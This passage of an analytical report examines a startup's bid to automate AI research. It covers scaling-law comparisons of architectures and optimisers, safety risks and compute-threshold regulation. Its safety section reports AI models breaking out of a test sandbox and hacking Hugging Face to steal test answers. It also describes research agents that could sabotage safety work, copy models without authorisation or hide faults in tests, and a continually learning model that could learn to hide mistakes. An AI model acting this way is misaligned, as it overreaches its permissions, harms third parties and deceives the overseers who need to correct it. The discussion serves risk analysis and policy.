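"Scales better" normally means a higher α, and Core Automation would need to show one to justify the phrase in its strict sense. But even after a billionfold increase in compute, this higher α would help slightly less than the lower *A*. A laboratory that found an architecture with the same α and a much lower *A* would have made a very valuable discovery.

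### Hybrids against transformers

Merrill and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI ran the best controlled comparison at a large scale. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in their earlier transformer, Olmo 3, with recurrent ones and trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. Both models have about 7 billion weights and train at about the same speed, although the team also made a few other small changes.

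The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on ordinary web text with 35% fewer tokens, and the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer. It did slightly worse on coding after pretraining, but led in every main category after a further stage of training. When both models used the same method for handling long texts, the hybrid scored 76.9 on a test with 64,000 tokens, and the transformer scored 70.9. A different method, which the team thought would suit the hybrid, raised its score to 85.0.

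To find out how the advantage changes with scale, the team trained matched models with 60 million to 1 billion weights, each with five different amounts of data. They used a version of the formula that separates the number of weights, *N*, from the number of training tokens, *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

There was no statistically clear difference in α or β between the two architectures, but *B* differed reliably. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, it was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. By itself, that 12% reduction would cut the data needed by a factor of (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8. The hybrid was therefore better by a roughly fixed multiple, and the experiment didn't show that this advantage grows with scale.

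The team projects that the saving in data will grow from 1.3 times at 1 billion weights to 1.9 times at 70 billion, a size far larger than the models used to fit the formula. At a training budget of 10²² calculations, the formula predicts a loss 0.042 lower for the hybrid, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) helps explain where the advantage comes from. Hybrids were better overall, especially at predicting words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs. Transformers stayed competitive when the answer was already in the text, or when the model had to close a structure such as a pair of brackets.

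HOPE also beat a transformer in language modelling, though at a smaller scale. Behrouz and colleagues trained both from scratch and averaged their accuracy on a set of language and common-sense tests. With 760 million weights and 30 billion training tokens, HOPE scored 52.3% and the transformer 50.1%. With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, they scored 58.0% and 53.4%. The gap doubled, but the larger models also trained on about twice as much data per weight, and two sizes are too few to estimate α.

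HOPE was much weaker at finding details. It scored 14.8% at picking out the right item among several similar ones in a text of 16,000 tokens, while the transformer scored 61.4%. A version of HOPE that kept ordinary attention scored 60.8%. This result and Olmo Hybrid suggest that new architectures may do best by keeping some attention.

Developers have already started to switch from pure transformers to hybrids. Merrill and colleagues list hybrids from Nvidia, Qwen and Kimi, trained with up to 9 billion weights active per token and on up to 36 trillion tokens. These models show that hybrids can work at that scale, but most have no matched transformer for comparison. They also make Core Automation's task harder, because beating a pure transformer is no longer enough to be ahead of the field.

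### Shampoo and Muon

Changing the optimiser is a smaller step than replacing the whole learning algorithm, and much stronger evidence supports it. The standard optimiser, AdamW, scales the change to each weight using that weight's recent gradients. A gradient measures how strongly the loss responds to a change in the weight, and its sign indicates which way to move the weight to reduce the loss.

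Weights in a neural network are arranged in grids, and looking at each weight separately can lose information. Suppose a two-by-two grid has the gradients in the first column of this table. For simplicity, the optimisers ignore all earlier steps.

| Row of the grid | Gradients | AdamW's rescaled step | Shampoo's or Muon's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50.5 and 49.5 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Second | 49.5 and 50.5 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

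The main pattern in the gradients is that all four weights should move together. A second pattern, 100 times weaker, is that the weights on the diagonal should move slightly more than the others. AdamW makes all four steps the same size, so the weaker pattern disappears. Shampoo and Muon give both patterns equal strength, so the model can learn from the weaker one too.

Shampoo does this by keeping two running averages, *L* and *R*. If *G* is the grid of gradients, *L* is the average of *GG*ᵀ, which records how the rows vary together, and *R* is the average of *G*ᵀ*G*, which does the same for the columns. The original version of the optimiser takes a step in proportion to *L*^(−1/4) *G* *R*^(−1/4). Calculating those powers is slow for large grids. To tackle this, the machine-learning researcher Rohan Anil and his colleagues published a method for distributing Shampoo's calculations in 2021.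 SOAP, a later variant, uses Shampoo's averages to choose a better set of coordinates and then runs Adam in them.

Muon leaves out the two averages. It smooths the gradients over recent steps, then applies a short series of matrix multiplications that bring all the patterns to nearly the same strength. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) shows that Shampoo gives the same step as Muon if its averages include only the current gradient. Muon needs less memory than AdamW, while SOAP needs much more.

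### Whether the gains shrink as models grow

In the test by Wen and colleagues, the lead of optimisers such as Muon and SOAP over AdamW shrank to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. If that trend continued, they would have little advantage over AdamW for the largest models. Muon was best with less data per weight, but SOAP overtook it at eight or more times the usual amount.

Qiu and colleagues argue that poor settings for the larger models can cause such a decline. Researchers usually tune an optimiser on small models and then use a rule to choose the settings for larger ones, because tuning a large model takes too much compute. With rules derived separately for each optimiser, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared. Small errors matter a great deal because, when α is 0.05,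 a 2% change in loss corresponds to about 40% of the compute.

A third set of results fits Qiu's account slightly better. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) gives Muon's loss as 0.057 lower than AdamW's at 124 million weights, 0.042 lower at 350 million and 0.041 lower at 760 million. If we ignore *E* and take α as 0.05, those differences are equivalent to roughly 1.4, 1.3 and 1.3 times the compute. The decline is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements.

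*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some decline. Larger networks may learn to even out the patterns in their data by themselves, so Muon or SOAP would help less. The paper also estimates that differences in how well researchers tune AdamW can change the measured speed-up by 0.2 to 0.3, enough to explain most of the disagreement.

The advantage also appears in models with far more than 1.2 billion weights. Khona and colleagues, at Nvidia, trained models with up to 72 billion weights, about 8 billion of them active for each token, and used trillions of tokens in some runs. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. Much of their work used very large batches, with up to 100 million tokens processed between weight updates. AdamW performs worse with such large batches, so the advantage could be smaller at batch sizes that suit it.

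A lower loss after the same amount of data doesn't always mean faster training. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 comparisons that used equal amounts of data. But on the language models, AdamW did better in the same training time, because the standard Muon program spent more than half of that time on the optimiser. Muon's results also suffered more from badly chosen settings. The models were small, and better software can reduce the time spent on the optimiser.

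*Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found the same problem in a kind of model that generates images. In models with 1.3 billion to 15 billion weights, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps and improved a measure of image quality by 13% to 19%. But each Muon step took longer, and AdamW reached the intermediate losses sooner at every size.

Researchers are still finding improvements. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (Hägele, Hernández-Cano et al., 2026) changes how an optimiser treats the overall size of a grid of weights. Existing optimisers let this size drift as a side effect of learning. The new method holds it fixed and learns separate numbers for how strongly each row and column should count. It works with either Adam or Muon, and on large models it reached AdamW's loss with about half the compute. The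 improvement held across a wide range of compute, as we would expect from a lower *A*.

### What a convincing demonstration would contain

A comparison of architectures at several sizes would be convincing only if Core Automation tuned the rival designs as carefully as its own. The rivals should include a good hybrid with a modern optimiser, since a transformer with AdamW is now easy to beat. The company would need to report the loss for a given amount of data, compute and training time, because a design can do better on one of these measures than on another. Testing whether models can recall details from long texts would reveal the weakness that HOPE and other recurrent models share.

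Core Automation should also use the smaller runs to predict the loss of the largest one, and publish the prediction before training it. Merrill and colleagues' formula, fitted to models of up to about 1 billion weights, predicted the loss at 7 billion to within 0.3%. For a transformer with 32 billion weights, the error was 1.7%. By Qiu's conversion, that error is equivalent to about a third of the compute, as much as many of the optimiser gains, so a forecast from small models can't replace the final large run.

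Core Automation could afford a test on the scale of Olmo Hybrid. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight for each token, so training a model with 7 billion weights on 6 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²³ calculations. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed would need about 175,000 hours, which would cost around $500,000 at $3 an hour. Two runs would use about 2% of a $50 million compute budget. Testing models as large as the leading commercial ones would cost far more.

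To show continual learning, a model should learn from hundreds of tasks in sequence, including its own failures, without a person preparing a demonstration for each one. After every few tasks, testers would measure whether it could use the new knowledge and what it had forgotten. For comparison, they would run the same model with fixed weights and give it notes or the full history, at equal cost.

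The hundredfold reduction in data that Tworek reportedly sought in January is far beyond any of these published savings.

| Change | Saving | Scale of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid instead of a transformer (Merrill and colleagues) | 1.5 times less data for the same loss on web text, 2 times less for the same MMLU score | 7 billion weights |
| Muon or SOAP instead of AdamW (Wen and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues) | 1.1 to 1.4 times faster training | 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights |
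| Separate control of weight size (Hägele and colleagues) | About 2 times less compute | Large models that use part of their weights for each token |
| Core Automation's reported target | 100 times less data | Not stated |

Olmo 3 trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, so a hundredfold reduction would mean matching it with 59 billion. According to the fitted formula, a transformer of the same size trained on that little data would have a loss about 0.26 higher. The hybrid's lower *B* would recover about 0.05 of that. A new method that changed only *B* would have to cut it by 64% to recover the full 0.26, compared with the hybrid's 12%. Even if the savings from a hybrid and the best new optimiser multiplied perfectly, they would come to a factor of three or four, and Core Automation would still have to find another factor of at least 25.

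## Safety risks of an automated lab and the rules that apply

If Core Automation found a learning algorithm that needs 100 times less data, powerful models could become much cheaper to train, and its agents could immediately start looking for the next improvement. Its plan raises two safety worries. Automated research could improve AI faster than people can check the results, and a model that keeps learning after deployment may become different from the version its developer tested.

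### Research that outruns its checks

Suppose testers need six weeks to examine each new generation of models, and a new generation arrives every six months. The testers finish more than four months before the next one arrives. If automation made progress five times as fast, a new generation would arrive about every five weeks, before the testers had finished with the last one. The developer could wait for them, but it might then fall behind a competitor that didn't wait.

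In an August 2026 report, the American think tank IFP described what could go wrong. Models might gain dangerous abilities, for example in biology or hacking, before anyone had built defences. They might also improve faster than a company's methods for monitoring them. A company far ahead of the rest could keep its strongest models for itself and gain a large advantage in business, hacking or persuasion, though IFP calls this risk speculative.

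Automation could also weaken a laboratory's internal oversight. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that research agents might sabotage safety work or set up an unauthorised copy of a model for dangerous purposes. An agent that writes both the training code and the tests could hide a fault in both.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Research agents had cheated to raise their scores before, but this time the cheating harmed another company, which contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

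OpenAI paused parts of its model development in response, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment means making a model's goals and behaviour match its developer's intentions. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

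The incident is good evidence that oversight can fail, but it doesn't show that research is about to become five times faster. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was a doubling, and IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent tests had found no general speed-up by August. The compute needed for experiments may keep research much slower than the number of agents would suggest. Agents can also help with checking, so testing may get faster too.

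Core Automation also starts far behind larger laboratories. It has no known model, and faster progress there would at first only give it abilities that those laboratories' models already have and that others have already studied. That protection could be short-lived, however, because a laboratory two years behind the leaders but improving three times as fast would catch up in one year.

Core Automation might pose a risk even if it never catches up with larger labs. *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* reports that Tworek has described a possible future in which one research breakthrough improves a model "in all domains at the same time". If his company made such a breakthrough and the method leaked or a departing researcher took it elsewhere, a laboratory with far more compute could use it at once. The compute limit would also offer less protection, because a more efficient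 algorithm gets more out of the same chips. For now, the spread of such a method seems a more plausible danger than Core Automation's own agents setting off a runaway acceleration.

### A model that no longer matches its tests

When a developer tests a model for safety, the results describe the particular set of weights it tested. They still describe a fixed model a year later, but a model that learns from its users will have changed since the test.

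In the café example, training on orders with vouchers changed the price of a plain coffee, even though the new data included no plain coffees. New training could weaken a model's safety training in the same way. After a month of learning from accountants, a model might become more willing to help with a cyberattack, even if no one had mentioned cyberattacks. Users could also deliberately teach it bad behaviour. And if it learned from whether users accepted its work, it might learn to hide mistakes instead of admitting them.

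Small risks add up when updates are frequent. If each daily update had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking an important safeguard, the chance of at least one break in a year would be 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%. Giving each customer its own continually learning model would limit the damage from any one break, but the developer would have thousands of models to test.

Tworek has complained that models often produce gibberish after taking in new information, which strengthens the concern that they could also lose a safeguard this way. Gibberish is easy to notice, but a model that lost a safeguard while staying fluent and competent could keep working for weeks before anyone found out.

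The best reply is that a company can still check a model that learns after deployment. It can collect updates, apply them to a copy, test the copy and go back to the old weights if something is wrong. Methods that keep a model close to its original behaviour, such as self-distillation, should also reduce the risk. Tests of models with fixed weights are incomplete too, because those models behave differently when they have notes, tools or a long conversation in their context.

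Testing every update is practical for common failures but harder for rare ones. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests, a tester needs about 30,000 suitable requests. Running those every night may be affordable, but people would have to keep writing new ones because a model could learn the old ones. A company would also have to give up some of the speed that makes continual learning attractive, and whether it did would depend on its policies and its customers' demands.

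### Tworek's view of extinction risk

Tworek said in January 2026 that he was not very worried about AI causing human extinction. According to the unsigned summary, he reasoned that no human wants humanity to go extinct and that capitalism is "fully aligned" on not killing everyone. He was more worried that entertainment would become more interesting than the real world and that people would retreat into virtual reality, which he called a human problem. He also thought society wasn't taking the automation of work seriously enough.

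His first reason deals with deliberate destruction, but the usual worry is about accidents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face even though nobody at the company wanted them to. The break-in was far less serious than extinction, but it shows that a company's good intentions don't guarantee that its models will behave well.

The argument about capitalism is stronger. A company that harms its customers loses them, and OpenAI had commercial as well as moral reasons to shut down the unreleased model involved. Commercial pressure works best on failures that are visible, frequent and small enough to learn from, and works badly on a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people.

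Suppose a company worth $4 billion could add $1 billion to its value by skipping a safety test, at a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing everyone. Shareholders can lose at most the $4 billion, so their expected financial loss is $400,000, while the expected death toll is about 800,000. Few investors would knowingly accept that risk, since they would die too. But nobody can measure it precisely, and a company with $1 billion to gain has a strong reason to believe it is zero.

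Tworek's confidence in capitalism is in tension with his complaint that competition makes laboratories neglect valuable research. Competition could also lead them to neglect safety tests that delay a release.

None of this shows that extinction is likely. Tworek gave a short answer near the end of a podcast, before the Hugging Face incident and his company's launch, so he may have changed his mind. But his two reasons are too weak to justify running an automated laboratory without safeguards, and he didn't suggest doing so.

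### Automated research as a warning sign

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities a model might gain and describe what the company will do if it gains them. Automating AI research is often on the list, along with helping to make weapons and carrying out cyberattacks.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, set two such thresholds. A model reached the "high" level if it helped each researcher as much as a good mid-career research engineer would. It reached "critical" if it could do the research by itself, or if progress ran about five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. Nolan reports that OpenAI has pledged to pause development at the critical level until it can build better controls. Some outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident might have crossed a critical threshold, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

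During 2026, developers found it harder to tell how capable their models were. By March, Anthropic had admitted that it "is becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed its AI research thresholds, Transformer reported. METR's analyses put Anthropic's pace in October at anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. A company that had promised to act when progress doubled could have used those figures to justify either acting or waiting.

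Core Automation's goal is to automate AI research, an ability that others treat as a warning sign. The main press reports on its launch and funding describe no safety policy or commitment to outside testing, but they are mostly about money and staff, so this is weak evidence that it has neither. A company with no product has less need for a policy on releasing models, but its research agents can do harm before it has anything to sell. Core Automation could already publish what its agents may access, who can stop them, and what result would make it pause an experiment.

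### Whether the law would reach the company

The main laws on advanced AI cover developers based on how much compute they used to train a model. If a GPU does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $3 an hour, the thresholds correspond to the following costs.

| Rule | Training operations | Approximate cost | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10²³ | $208,000 | The model can generate language, images or video |
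| EU, model with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ | $21 million | The European Commission can also designate a model |
| California and New York, frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | $208 million | None |
| California and New York, large frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | $208 million | Over $500 million in revenue the year before |

Core Automation is known to have raised $100 million. Half of that would buy about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, well short of the American thresholds even if the company used them all in a single run. If it also raised the full $500 million in its August filing and spent half of the total on compute, it could afford one run of 10²⁶ operations, using about 70% of the compute budget.

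Even then, most of California's rules would not apply. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Core Automation would not count as large because it has no revenue, and its investors' revenue would count only if they controlled the company or shared a parent with it. As a smaller frontier developer, it would have to publish basic information when it released a model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

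The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Only large frontier developers can be fined, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day and adds independent audits from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

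Core Automation could build on another developer's open model. California counts the compute from the original training run together with the compute from later changes. But a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute, so adapting someone else's model probably wouldn't make Core Automation one.

The EU's rules could apply to Core Automation much sooner. A training run the size of Olmo Hybrid's, about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, would exceed the threshold that the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives for identifying general-purpose models. If Core Automation offered such a model in Europe, it would have to provide documentation and a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties, including notifying the Commission and taking steps to keep the model safe and secure. They can contest the systemic-risk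 classification, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company without revenue, the €15 million limit would apply.

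It is less certain whether the EU law applies if the company keeps its models to itself. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the law may cover models a developer never releases. But a model that an American company used only for its own research in the United States would be a difficult case. Core Automation is therefore probably outside the strictest rules in all of these places today, and could remain so until it trains a much larger model.

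### What compute thresholds miss

Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size times the amount of data it processes. If Core Automation cut the data by a factor of 100 without extra passes over it, a model of the same size would need about 100 times less compute. A model as capable as one that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train could then take 10²⁴ and cost about $2 million. It would be just as capable of doing harm but fall below both the American threshold and the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

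The Commission could still designate such a model as a systemic risk if it knew about the model. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The legislature stated in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new laws may then be necessary.

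The EU's threshold can also be too low. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon exceed 10²⁵ operations, a level based on 2023 technology. Raising the threshold would exempt ordinary models but make regulators more likely to miss an unusually efficient one.

A compute threshold for each model also does not cover research. A company's agents could run 17,000 small experiments, using 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in total, without training any model that comes near the limit. Even if none of those models were dangerous, the experiments could produce an algorithm that makes the next model dangerous.

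Continual learning also complicates the count, because California includes later training in a model's total. A model that started with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and learned from its users at 10²³ a day after release would cross the threshold 500 days later. The law also requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version, and large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide which changes qualify. That works for a model with two or three releases a year, but a model that changes every night has no obvious point at which it becomes a new version.

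Laws can also apply based on what a model can do. IFP describes a federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require reports on internal models able to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. That criterion is much closer to what Core Automation is trying to build, though ability is harder to measure than compute. IFP also found that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident, so even companies fully covered by these laws can keep serious failures private.

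Congress may change the state rules. A discussion draft from June would freeze state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's requirements for frontier models closely follow the state laws.

### The call to prepare for a slowdown

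On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Clark reprinted the full text in *Import AI 467* and put the number of signatures at about 1,337.

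The signers wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted a way for everyone to slow down together and a way to check that they had, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Many of the signers would gain financially from faster progress, which makes their concern more credible. But the statement does not bind their employers, and shared rules could also protect the leading companies from new competitors. IFP also objects that "pacing" could mean almost anything. It proposes agreeing in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky. Once a company begins such research, it would move the staff and compute involved to safety work or useful applications. IFP's suggested government guidelines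 would also specify how much human oversight a continuously learning model needs.

In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a common pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it.

An agreement among only the largest laboratories would leave Core Automation free to continue, and perhaps to hire researchers who wanted to move faster. Including Core Automation would be fairer, but the agreement would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can find a cluster of 100,000 GPUs much more easily than thousands of five-day experiments on eight GPUs each. A reasonable compromise would leave small experiments alone but require laboratories of any size to report a method that sharply reduces the compute needed for a powerful model.
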